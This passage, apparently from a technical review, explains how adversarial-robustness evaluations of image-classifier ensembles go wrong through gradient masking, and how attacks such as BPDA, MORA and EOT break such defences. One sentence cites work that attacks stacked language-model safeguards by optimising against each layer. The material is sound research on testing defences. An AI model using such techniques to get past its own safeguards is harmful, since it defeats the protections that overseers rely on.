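How much the loss matters depends on the model. Yu and colleagues ran 100-step PGD with each loss on fifteen CIFAR-10 models at a limit of 8/255. On eleven of them, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.7 points. Three of the other four show how differently models can behave:

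| Defence | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| YOPO | 87.2% | 46.1% | 47.0% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| MMA training | 83.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 39.8% |

The first defence kept nearly all its clean accuracy under cross-entropy PGD but lost half of it when the loss changed. On the second, the margin loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy. On the third, all the losses gave similar results but missed at least seven points of error that AutoAttack found. A tester should therefore run at least two losses and count the worst result for each image. Even when the losses agree, they may miss errors that another attack would find.

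In an ensemble that averages probabilities, each member has its own softmax, and a very confident member can contribute almost nothing to the gradient while the others still contribute. The attack then targets only some of the members without visibly failing. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which proposed averaging adversarially trained networks, checked for this by removing the softmax and running PGD on the members' logit margins. It kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling.

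### The error-correcting-codes ensemble

Verma and Swami proposed an ensemble in 2019 whose combining rule comes from telecommunications. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. Each member learns to output one digit of the string, and the ensemble picks the class whose codeword lies closest to the members' combined output. If any two codewords differ in at least θ places, the answer stays right as long as at most $\lfloor(\theta-1)/2\rfloor$ members are wrong. With θ = 7, for example, an attacker would have to fool at least four members.

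The guarantee depends on the members' independence, but *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) notes that the members came in groups of four that shared early layers. A change that corrupts the shared features can flip several digits at once.

The original evaluation reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit (ε) of 0.031, which was not suspicious in itself. But on a curve of accuracy against ε, the ensemble still had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all the test images identical. The classifier then gives them all the same label, and because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, that label is right for at most 10% of them. Worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 10% for any classifier, so a figure near 40% proves that the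 attack was failing.

Verma and Swami concluded the opposite. They described accuracy as dropping rapidly to near zero as ε grew, and took this as crucial evidence that the robustness was genuine and did not depend on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues point out in the 2020 re-test that accuracy fell but never reached zero.

The cause was in the code, where each member's output passed through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The combining rule took the logarithm of the result and fed it to a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. A sigmoid is almost flat for large inputs. At an input of 20 it differs from 1 by only two billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so the computed slope is zero. Numbers can also round to zero or become infinite in the logarithms and the softmax.

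Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm in the combining rule, and replaced the cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. They then searched more thoroughly, aiming separately at each of the nine wrong classes, running each of these attacks from five random starts, and keeping any image that fooled the ensemble at any of the 100 steps. Accuracy fell below 5%. Repairing the gradient accounted for at least 37 of the roughly 52 points lost, and the more thorough search accounted for the rest.

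*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) observes that neither the original paper nor the re-test included a black-box attack on this ensemble. Comparing black-box and white-box results is a standard check for gradient masking.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masking, most of which take little work to check for, but they say the list may not cover every case.

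With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the whole image, so every attack should reach 0% accuracy, and one that doesn't is broken. This check would have flagged both the codes ensemble and the ballot classifier, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error at the limit of interest. Another of Mahmood and colleagues' ballot networks, VGG-16 trained on the harder marks, kept 45.3% accuracy under unlimited cross-entropy attacks, so it clearly failed the check. Yet at 16/255 the cross-entropy and margin losses gave nearly the same accuracy, 49.2% and 49.5%. A masked model can also pass the check, because a large perturbation may carry the image out of a flat or jagged region that stops a small one.

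The same runs give a curve of accuracy against ε, which should never rise, because a larger limit allows every image that a smaller one does. For ResNet-20 trained on the harder ballot marks, cross-entropy attacks left 16.8% accuracy at 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, while the margin loss left 0% at all three. A rising curve like this proves that the attack is failing, but a falling one is only weak evidence that the attack is good. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studied defences that compress the image before classifying it, argues that a model which fails at large ε is more likely to be truly robust at small ε, because the limit doesn't affect masking. This argument is too strong, because a larger limit usually brings larger steps, which can get past obstacles that stop smaller ones.

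If single-step FGSM beats an attack with many steps, the longer attack is probably getting stuck. But gradients can be masked even when the longer attack does better. The Inception v3 network with single-step adversarial training resisted single-step attacks and fell to iterative ones, yet its gradient at the original image was badly misleading. If the gradient is exactly zero, both attacks return the original image and have the same success rate.

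Another sign of masking is a black-box attack that does better than the white-box ones. This sign exposed masking in the Inception network and in thermometer encoding with adversarial training. In the latter's original evaluation, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while images transferred from another adversarially trained model left 67%. Random sampling offers a similar comparison, because if 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit include an adversarial example and PGD finds none, PGD is not searching properly. The black-box check works only if the black-box attack is strong. Transferred images will do poorly against an ensemble trained to resist transfer, such as DVERGE, whether or not its gradients are masked, so a tester also needs attacks that query the ensemble itself.

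A plot of the loss surface can show both that gradients are masked and why. The tester picks two directions from the image, usually one that leads to a known adversarial example and one at right angles to it, and computes the loss on a grid. For the Inception network, the plot showed a sharp bend right beside the original image and a quite different slope further out. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss of a randomised ensemble and found many spikes. Fixing the random numbers removed most of them but left a marked dip in which gradient descent could get stuck. Such plots take judgement to read and show only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The tester also often knows the useful direction only after a successful attack.

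Two further checks test the gradient itself. *Keep It Real* replaced one defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had carried almost no information. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on image filters, compares the computed gradient with slopes measured directly, by moving the image slightly in random directions and recording the change in loss. The comparison can detect an incorrect gradient, but not a correct one that leads the attack to a poor solution, as happened with the Inception network.

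The test's mismatches also need to be compared with the size of the slopes. DRIFT reports a median gradient length of 1.67 and mismatches of 0.001 to 0.01 on ImageNet. At the usual image size of 224 × 224 pixels, a gradient of that length would typically give a slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction. If the reported mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes.

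### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks wait for something to look odd. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test that creates a known vulnerability and asks whether the attack can find it. For each test image it works as follows:

1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation limit (999 in most of their tests) and one point at its very edge, in a corner where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
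2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the features that come out.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge point in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones, since very large or small logits can stop an attack by themselves.
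5. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the modified network.

The edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so a sound attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of 95%. They also try random points, about as many as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy, and the tester can make it harder by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the edge point.

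The difficulty setting separates weak attacks from strong ones. For one defence, the original PGD attack had left 32.3% accuracy, Auto-PGD 8.2% and a third attack, FAB, 0.7%. As the test became harder, the first two found the planted examples less often, while FAB still found them every time.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences with flawed evaluations, and it flagged eleven. The codes ensemble was among them, though testing it required an ensemble of new last layers instead of the usual single one. Two of the eleven had not yet been broken. For one of these, the original attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score on the test and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or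 less. The test later also flagged the defence that Zhang and colleagues examined.

Two flawed evaluations still passed the planted test. One was for EMPIR, an ensemble of networks that compute at different numerical precisions. The attack was sound, but the evaluation code directed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network classifies every original image correctly, which makes the two labels always the same. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal the flaw.

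Four of the improved attacks in the study failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted, so a failed test doesn't prove that the defence works, or even that the attack is useless. These failures suggest that stronger attacks remain to be found.

### Why passing every check is not proof

Each diagnostic checks for a result that a sound attack would produce, but an unsound attack can produce it too if its fault lies elsewhere. In ADP's original results, accuracy fell as the limit grew and the single-step attack was weaker than the iterative ones, as expected. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's training loss that would encourage masking. Yet ADP's true accuracy at a limit of 0.01 was zero, which the original attacks missed because they stopped too early.

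The planted test also has gaps. It hides its example at a random corner, while the examples that matter for the real model may be hard to find for different reasons. The test also replaces the last layer, and in many ensembles the combining rule comes after that layer. Replacing a combining rule that masks gradients with a plain linear layer removes the fault that the test should expose.

Defence papers still present the older checks as evidence of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that attacks on its defence succeed more often with more steps and with a larger perturbation limit, and that the black-box Square attack is weaker than the white-box ones. Without these results the claim of robustness would not be credible, but they rule out only some crude failures. The case for the reported accuracy still depends on how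 hard someone has tried to attack that particular defence.

### Attacking around the masked part

A tester who suspects that a particular component is masking the gradients has two common ways to get around it. The first is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, from the image to the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies together the slopes of the components in reverse order. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the suspect component with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

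Many defences clean up the image with some function $g$ before a classifier $f$ sees it. Since the cleaned image resembles the original, $g(x) \approx x$, the natural substitute is a function that does nothing and has a slope of 1. The approximate gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The tester cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses it to update the uncleaned image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. This attack reduced accuracy to 9% against PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier.

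To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each digit's sudden jump with a gradual ramp. At a perturbation limit of 0.031, this reduced the accuracy of a network without adversarial training from the originally reported 50% to 0%. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. This was lower than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the network had trained only on adversarial examples from the weak attack.

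The second way is to build a simplified copy of the defence, attack the copy, and test the resulting images on the original. The copy keeps the trained weights and changes only the part suspected of masking the gradients, in both the forward and backward passes. Zhang and colleagues did this for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines predictions from several layers of one network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores, sorts them for each class and returns the third-highest. Most of the scores therefore have no direct influence on the output, and a small change in the image can alter which ones do. The copy replaced CrossMax with a simple average.

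Accuracy was much lower on the copy, either because CrossMax provides real robustness or because it only masks the gradient. Trying the copy's adversarial examples on the unmodified defence separates the two explanations, because real robustness would have stopped them. These examples lowered accuracy more than PGD run directly on the defence did, so at least a good part of CrossMax's apparent protection was masking. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 54.0% under direct PGD and 32.6% on images transferred from the copy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 34.6% and 22.2%.

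Only accuracy on the real defence counts, because the copy is a different model. The inequality $R^{*} \le R_A$ holds for images from any source, as long as they stay within the limit and the unmodified defence classifies them.

Neither BPDA nor attacking a copy is always the better choice. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, as a copy does, failed completely against PixelDefend and was far less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. Attacking a copy worked well against CrossMax. A copy is useful when most of the adversarial examples that fool it also fool the real defence, which the tester can find out only by trying them on that defence. BPDA evaluates the real defence at every step, so later steps can correct earlier errors, but it needs a substitute whose gradients point in roughly the right direction.

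## Attacking the rule that combines the members

CrossMax is an unusual combining rule, but the ordinary ones (averaging probabilities, counting votes and summing logits) also affect how well a gradient attack works, because each gives the members different weights in the gradient. An attack on the ensemble's output can therefore target the wrong members, even if each member's own gradients are sound.

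### How each rule weights the members

With two classes, let $k_m$ be member $m$'s lead, meaning its logit for the true class minus its logit for the other. The member is right when $k_m > 0$, and its probability for the true class is $p_m = 1/(1+e^{-k_m})$. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the gradient of that average $\bar p$ is

$$\nabla_x \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla_x k_m.$$

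The factor $p_m(1-p_m)$ comes from the softmax. It peaks at 0.25 for an undecided member and shrinks towards zero as the member becomes confident.

If three members give the true class probabilities of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.73. The first member has a weight of 0.0099 in the gradient and the others have 0.24 each, so the attack gives the first about 1/24 of the weight it gives each of the others. Yet changing the first member's output alone can change the ensemble's answer. If its probability falls to 0.01, the three probabilities match those in the earlier example, where averaging gives the wrong answer (at 0.403) and a majority vote gives the right one.

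Summing logits gives every member the same weight, because the logits don't pass through a softmax before they are added. A vote has no usable gradient, so an attacker has to replace it with something smoother. In *MORA*, Yu and colleagues divide each member's logits by 0.1 before the softmax, which turns its output into nearly a whole vote. A member with a confidence of 0.6 then contributes 0.98 of a vote, and the gradient for the member with a confidence of 0.99 is practically zero. Ignoring the most confident member doesn't weaken the attack here, because the attacker needs only two wrong votes and the two less confident members are the easiest to fool.

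Attackers who build adversarial examples on several substitute models face the same choice. According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the first such attack averaged the models' probabilities, and later ones combined their logits or their losses. Averaging the losses weights each member by $1-p_m$, which neglects the confident member even more:

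| What the attack changes | Weight of the member at 0.99 | Weight of each member at 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 24 |
| Average of the members' losses | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Sum of logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratio within a row matters, because PGD discards the size of the gradient.

The rules also differ in how far the attacker must reduce the members' leads, which are 4.60, 0.41 and 0.41 logits. To win a vote, the attacker must bring the two small leads down to zero, a total fall of 0.81. To bring the average probability below one half through the same two members, the attacker must push each one's probability below 0.255, a total fall of 2.95 logits. Lowering the average that far through the first member alone takes a fall of 5.44. When the ensemble sums logits, the leads must fall by 5.41 in total, in any combination. On this image, voting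 is the easiest rule to defeat and summing logits the hardest. A confident member that is right adds its whole lead to a sum of logits, but it can add at most 1 to a sum of probabilities and one vote to a count.

### When the members' gradients cancel

Some ensemble methods, such as GAL, train their members to have conflicting gradients. For three members, the lowest cosine similarity that all pairs can share is −0.5, which puts the gradients 120° apart. If the gradients are also equal in length, they add up to zero, and an attack that uses their sum has no direction to follow.

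This protection is partly real, because when three gradients sum to zero, no small step can lower all three leads at once. Any drop in one lead is offset by a combined rise in the other two. But an attacker can take larger steps and doesn't need to fool all three members.

Exact cancellation is also unlikely in a real network. Usually a remainder is left over, and even a tiny one moves the image at full speed. The danger is that it points the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a patch of the image by one unit lowers the leads of the first two members by 1 logit each and raises the third member's lead by 1.2, and that these slopes hold all the way to the perturbation limit. The effect on the sum of the probabilities is then

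$$-0.0099 - 0.24 + 1.2 \times 0.24 = +0.038$$

per unit. Brightening seems to help the defence, so PGD darkens the patch. After five units of darkening, the first two members are almost certain of the right class and the third of the wrong one. The average is 0.67 and can hardly fall further. Five units of brightening would have produced probabilities of 0.40, 0.01 and 0.998, with an average of 0.47, and the ensemble would have been wrong.

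The computed gradient was correct at the starting point, but it sent the attack in the wrong direction because the second and third members nearly cancelled, and the first, whose fall would have decided the outcome, had almost no weight. A random start might have worked, since the gradient points the right way beyond about 0.3 units of brightening. An attacker can't count on that with eight members and an image of thousands of pixels.

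### How MORA reweights the members

Yu and colleagues blame both effects, the softmax and the conflicting gradients, for the inflated accuracies of ensemble defences. Their attack, MORA (short for model-reweighing attack), is a form of PGD that adds a second term to the loss, computed from the members' own logits. One step works as follows:

1. Run the image through every member and through the ensemble. If the ensemble errs, stop and return the image.
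2. Give each member $m$ the weight

$$\lambda_m = \mathbf{1}[k_m > 0]\cdot\frac{1}{\tau M}\,s_{\hat y}\,(1+s_y-s_{\hat y}),$$

where $s$ is the softmax of the member's logits divided by a temperature τ, $y$ is the true class and $\hat y$ the strongest wrong one. With more than two classes, $k_m$ is the lead over $\hat y$. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[k_m>0]$ sets the weight of a member that already errs to zero.

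3. Add up the members' logits with these weights, and rescale the result so that the true class leads by exactly 1.
4. Rescale the ensemble's own output $\bar z$ in the same way, mix the two, and compute the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\Big(\beta\,N\big(\textstyle\sum_m \lambda_m z_m\big) + (1-\beta)\,N(\bar z),\; y\Big), \qquad N(z) = \frac{z}{z_y - z_{\hat y}}.$$

5. Move every pixel according to the sign of the gradient, carrying over some of the previous movement. The step size starts at 2ε and falls along a cosine curve almost to zero.

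Each member's weight measures how fast the ensemble's margin shrinks as that member's score for its strongest wrong class rises. MORA treats the weights and the rescaling factors as constants when it computes the gradient. The rescaling prevents the rounding problem described earlier. The parameter β sets the balance between attacking the individual members and attacking the whole ensemble. The basic attack runs 100 steps at each of five values of β from 0 to 1, and the full version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes.

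For two classes, the weight of an unfooled member reduces to $2p(1-p)/(\tau M)$, with $p$ computed at temperature τ. At τ = 1, three members at 0.99, 0.6 and 0.6 get weights of 0.0066, 0.16 and 0.16. The larger weights are 24 times the smaller one, as with plain averaging, so in this case the reweighing formula changes nothing as long as every member is right.

In their experiments with averaged probabilities, Yu and colleagues set the temperature τ to 5, which softens the three probabilities to 0.715, 0.520 and 0.520. The weights become 0.027, 0.033 and 0.033, a ratio of only 1.2. Once the ensemble's own term is mixed in at β = 0.5, the hesitant members have about 2.9 times the first member's influence on the gradient. This change in temperature is enough to reverse the decision about the patch, which the attack now brightens. The higher temperature gives the confident member more influence,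 but MORA still never focuses on that member while the others are right.

Dropping the fooled members has a separate effect. Suppose the attack has pushed the two hesitant members down to 0.49. Both are now wrong, but the average is still 0.66, so the ensemble is right. Plain averaging would still give each fooled member 25 times the weight of the first member. MORA's member term gives them no weight, so the whole term pushes on the first member, while the ensemble's term keeps some pressure on the other two.

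Reweighting can also send the attack in the wrong direction. If the attack brightened the patch in small steps, the second member would soon cross the threshold and drop out. The remaining weighted slopes, −0.21 for the first member and +0.30 for the third, would then make the attack darken the patch again. Large early steps make this reversal less likely, and trying several values of β gives the attack other chances to escape it, but reweighting can't guarantee a good direction when members truly conflict.

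### What each part of MORA contributes

Yu and colleagues tested MORA on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01, against 500 steps each of PGD, the C&W attack and the two Auto-PGD variants in AutoAttack. On DVERGE ensembles of three, five and eight members that average probabilities, MORA overtook all four after 7, 8 and 10 steps, respectively. On GAL ensembles of the same sizes, it needed 213, 14 and 31. A version without reweighting improved faster at first but struggled after about ten steps. This would make sense if equal weights are good enough until some members misclassify the input, and then waste effort on those members.

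They also built the attack up from ordinary PGD, one component at a time. The table gives the accuracy left on ensembles of five members, and each row includes the changes above it:

| Component added | DVERGE, averaging | DVERGE, voting | GAL, averaging | GAL, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 restarts of 100 steps | 58.1% | 49.6% | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| Momentum | 54.6% | 44.3% | 37.6% | 29.3% |
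| Stopping at the first success | 53.5% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 23.7% |
| Cosine step sizes | 50.7% | 40.9% | 28.6% | 19.2% |
| Members' logits in the loss | 42.9% | 41.3% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Rescaled logits | 41.0% | 43.9% | 19.1% | 21.1% |
| Reweighting | 40.0% | 34.9% | 17.1% | 12.9% |
| Aiming at each wrong class | 39.5% | 34.5% | 16.1% | 12.3% |

When the ensembles average probabilities, the reweighting that gives the attack its name contributes only one or two points, while putting the members' logits into the loss contributes almost eight. Some of that gain may come from the search over β, which replaces the random restarts in the same row. The better step sizes and the momentum are general improvements to PGD, not specific to ensembles, and they account for about half of the total fall on GAL.

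Voting gives the opposite result. There, using the members' logits and the rescaling slightly weakens the attack, and the reweighting then lowers the remaining accuracy by eight or nine points. This fits how voting works, since pushing a member further gains nothing once it votes for a wrong class, and the attack does better to target another member. Reweighting doesn't always help the attack, however. On an eight-member ADP ensemble that votes, it raised the remaining accuracy from 1.8% to 2.5%. When the ensembles sum logits, reweighting changed the accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either direction, as one would expect when the rule already weights the members equally.

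The same experiments show how a weak attack can mislead someone choosing a combining rule. Under ordinary PGD, the five-member DVERGE ensemble looked most robust with averaged probabilities, at 58.1%, compared with 51.3% for summed logits. Under the full MORA attack, the same members scored 39.5% with averaging and 49.6% with summed logits. Averaging had mainly made the gradient harder to use, whereas PGD had given a nearly correct figure for summed logits. Voting came last under MORA, at 34.5%, so the three rules rank in the same order as in the worked example above. Yu and colleagues found summed logits the most robust rule in nearly all their comparisons.

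They also counted how many members an attack had to fool. In ensembles of eight, an attack could succeed by fooling three members under averaging and two under summed logits. The usual argument for ensembles, that an attacker must fool most of the members, therefore holds only for voting. Yet voting was the weakest rule for most of the ensembles in these tests.

### EMPIR

A simpler attack is sometimes enough. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) proposed an ensemble that takes a majority vote of one ordinary 32-bit network and two low-precision networks, which store their weights and internal signals in only a few bits. Low-precision networks seem to resist attacks better but classify clean images less accurately. On CIFAR-10, both low-precision members used 2-bit signals, one with 4-bit weights and the other with 2-bit weights.

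The headline result was accuracy averaged over four attacks, which rose from 11.6% for a single ordinary network to 26.8% for the ensemble. This average is a poor measure of worst-case accuracy. Under PGD, the strongest of the four attacks, the ensemble had 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1, compared with 10.7% for the single network.

Two of the other figures should have raised doubts. The ensemble kept 48.5% accuracy under the C&W attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size and should therefore succeed on every image. Single-step FGSM also lowered accuracy more than the iterative attack BIM, to 20.5% compared with 24.6%.

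Sen and colleagues attacked the vote by averaging the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. While the ensemble is right, this leaves out the fooled members, much as MORA does. But once a wrong class wins, the gradient comes only from the members that chose it. Zimmermann and colleagues later found a labelling error in the evaluation code, and the two problems together meant that the attack could push the fooled members back towards the right answer.

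Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple alternative. They averaged the probabilities of all three members, treated the average as a single classifier, and ran 100 steps of PGD on its cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The same perturbations are allowed at a limit of 0.1, so EMPIR's worst-case accuracy there is at most 1.5%, compared with the reported 13.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues knew that this loss doesn't match the defence, since one badly wrong member can bring down the average without changing the vote. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and this one isn't. The attack worked anyway, and the result is valid because they counted errors on the real vote. They left open whether a consistent loss would bring the accuracy to zero.

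Unlike the ADP re-test, this one did not separate the effects of its changes, so it doesn't show how much of the original error came from the way the attack handled the vote. The new attack also ran for 100 steps instead of 40, used all the members, and did not have the labelling error.

### Combining defences that are already weak

An ensemble can combine whole defences as well as classifiers, and together they might stop attacks that each alone lets through. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew about them. They measured how large a change the attacker needed, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rather than fixing a limit in advance. For each combination, they attacked up to 100 correctly classified test images and succeeded on all of them.

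Feature squeezing compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colour levels rounds the pixel values, which destroys the gradient. He and colleagues followed the gradients of only the original and smoothed versions, and used the colour-reduced copy to check whether an image would pass. On MNIST, the average change to an image was 4.76, 23% more than against colour reduction alone.

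On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination took a smaller change than fooling colour reduction alone, 0.60 against 0.95. This is odd, because an image that passes the combined test should usually fool the colour-reduced classifier as well. Most likely the attack on colour reduction alone had not found the smallest change. A poor search makes a defence look better whether the results are reported as distances or as accuracy under attack.

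The second combination consisted of one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Its designers expected that an attacker could not fool all the relevant members at once, so disagreement among them would expose the attack. He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random for each image and added up the attack losses of every member able to output that digit. All those members agreed on the wrong answer in every case. The average change was 2.50, or 81% more than for a single classifier. The random choice of target may explain part of the increase, because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can usually succeed with a smaller change.

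For the third combination, He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. At each step, the attack targeted whichever detector had the highest output. Combining the detectors raised the change needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18.

He and colleagues suggest that the combination was weak because examples that fool one detector often fool another. Their figures support this only in part. Examples made against the other two detectors fooled the detector by Feinman and colleagues 92% and 96% of the time, but examples made against that detector fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. Transfer between the other two was about 50% in either direction. An attack that relied on transfer alone would have left many images detected, yet the joint attack evaded all three detectors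 every time. As with DVERGE, low transfer between the parts gave little protection against a joint attack.

Combining defences may still help. If an attack must change an image 60% or 80% more to succeed, a fair number of images could be protected when the size of the change is limited. But He and colleagues judged the larger changes still small and, on CIFAR-10, imperceptible.

### Ensemble defences from 2025

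Two ensemble defences published in 2025 were tested with AutoAttack as well as PGD, a clear improvement on the early evaluations, but neither was tested with an attack that reweights the members.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, adversarially train three small networks and average their probabilities. When two members disagree about an image, the third trains harder on it, because such images tend to lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, the most robust version kept 59.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 54.6% under a PGD version of the C&W attack and 51.8% under AutoAttack.

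The gap between the first and last figures shows that PGD alone would have been misleading. Li and colleagues also found that increasing the weight of their new training term raised accuracy under PGD and the similar attack MIM but slightly lowered it under C&W and AutoAttack. A designer who tuned this weight with PGD would have mistaken a slight loss of robustness for a gain.

MORA might lower the 51.8% further, but the difference is probably small for this type of ensemble. Yu and colleagues attacked a three-member ensemble that was trained with DVERGE and adversarial training and averaged its members' probabilities. Accuracy was 42.70% under AutoAttack and 42.65% under MORA. When the same members were combined by voting, the gap was 1.7 points. The large gaps occurred in ensembles without adversarial training.

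In *Two is Better than One*, Jung and Song (2025) start from one adversarially trained network and make several smaller copies by removing different connections. For each image, the ensemble runs the copies one after another and averages their outputs, stopping early when the confidence and the latest change in the average satisfy a stopping rule. With 80% of the connections removed and perturbations limited to 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.7% under PGD and 48.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% and 48.0% for the original network.

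The stopping rule gives an attacker a new target. The attacker may need to fool only the first copies, provided they are confident enough for the ensemble to stop there. A tiny change in the image can also cause a jump in the number of copies used before the ensemble stops, and gradients don't capture such jumps. None of the attacks that Jung and Song report (PGD, AutoAttack, C&W and DeepFool) has a component designed to exploit either weakness.

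In one of Jung and Song's comparisons, with half the connections removed, early stopping raised accuracy from 50.8% to 52.4% under AutoAttack and from 54.3% to 56.1% under PGD. They suggest that larger ensembles may suffer from conflicts between their members. Another possibility is that the stopping rule interferes with the attack. A tester could tell the two apart with the kind of test Zhang and colleagues used on CrossMax, making adversarial examples on the version that always runs every copy and trying them on the version that stops early.

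Researchers outside image classification have begun to test the parts of a combined defence in this way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats a stack of language-model safeguards as an ensemble and attacks them with a search that optimises the quantity each one computes.

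## Attacking an ensemble that picks a member at random

A randomised ensemble has no combining rule to attack, because it runs only one member for each prediction. This also makes it as cheap to run as a single network. If it draws member $m$ with probability $\alpha_m$, its expected accuracy on an image $x'$ with true label $y$ is the total probability of the members that classify the image correctly:

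$$a(x') = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[f_m(x') = y].$$

The attacker looks for the allowed $x'$ that makes this sum smallest. If the ensemble has few members and their probabilities are known, a tester can calculate $a(x')$ exactly by running each member once on $x'$. Finding the minimum is harder because $a(x')$, like a vote count, stays constant until some member changes its answer. It therefore has no usable gradient, and the attack needs a smoother substitute.

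### Averaging over the random draws

Attackers usually use expectation over transformation (EOT) instead, a method first developed to make adversarial examples that still work when physical conditions change. At each step, the attack averages the loss over the defence's random draws and follows the gradient of that average. A change that helps under one draw but hurts under the others contributes little, so the attack moves in directions that work for most draws.

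Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence that randomly resizes each image and places it at a random position on a slightly larger blank square, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. The defence's designers had attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Under their attack, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set, and EOT over the full range got past the defence. Randomised defences have generally fared badly. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) lists several that looked strong until someone adapted an attack to them, in one case three years after publication.

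For an ensemble that draws a member at random, the same idea gives expected-loss PGD, which follows the gradient of $\sum_m \alpha_m L(f_m(x'), y)$. Some papers call it adaptive PGD or APGD, but it is unrelated to the Auto-PGD in AutoAttack. The attack seemed more reliable here than against defences that randomise the image, such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Those defences have so many possible draws that an attacker must estimate the average from a sample, and a small sample can give a poor estimate. With two or three members, the attacker can compute the average exactly. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason to trust their evaluation in *Randomization matters*.

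But even an exact average of the members' losses is not an average of their errors. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already pointed out that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be arbitrarily ineffective.

### The game-theoretic case for randomising

Pinot and colleagues treat defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker, who knows the choice, modifies the images. The attacker can tailor the modifications to any fixed classifier. The defender would then do better with a different classifier, and the attacker would respond with a different attack. They prove that, for two-class problems where the attacker incurs a small penalty for modifying images, no deterministic classifier and attack are each the best response to the other.

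Picking a member at random can make an ensemble harder to attack than any of its members alone. Suppose brightening an image fools only member A and darkening it fools only member B. Either member alone has 0% accuracy against the right attack. But if the ensemble picks each with equal chance, the attacker has to choose between brightening and darkening, and succeeds half the time.

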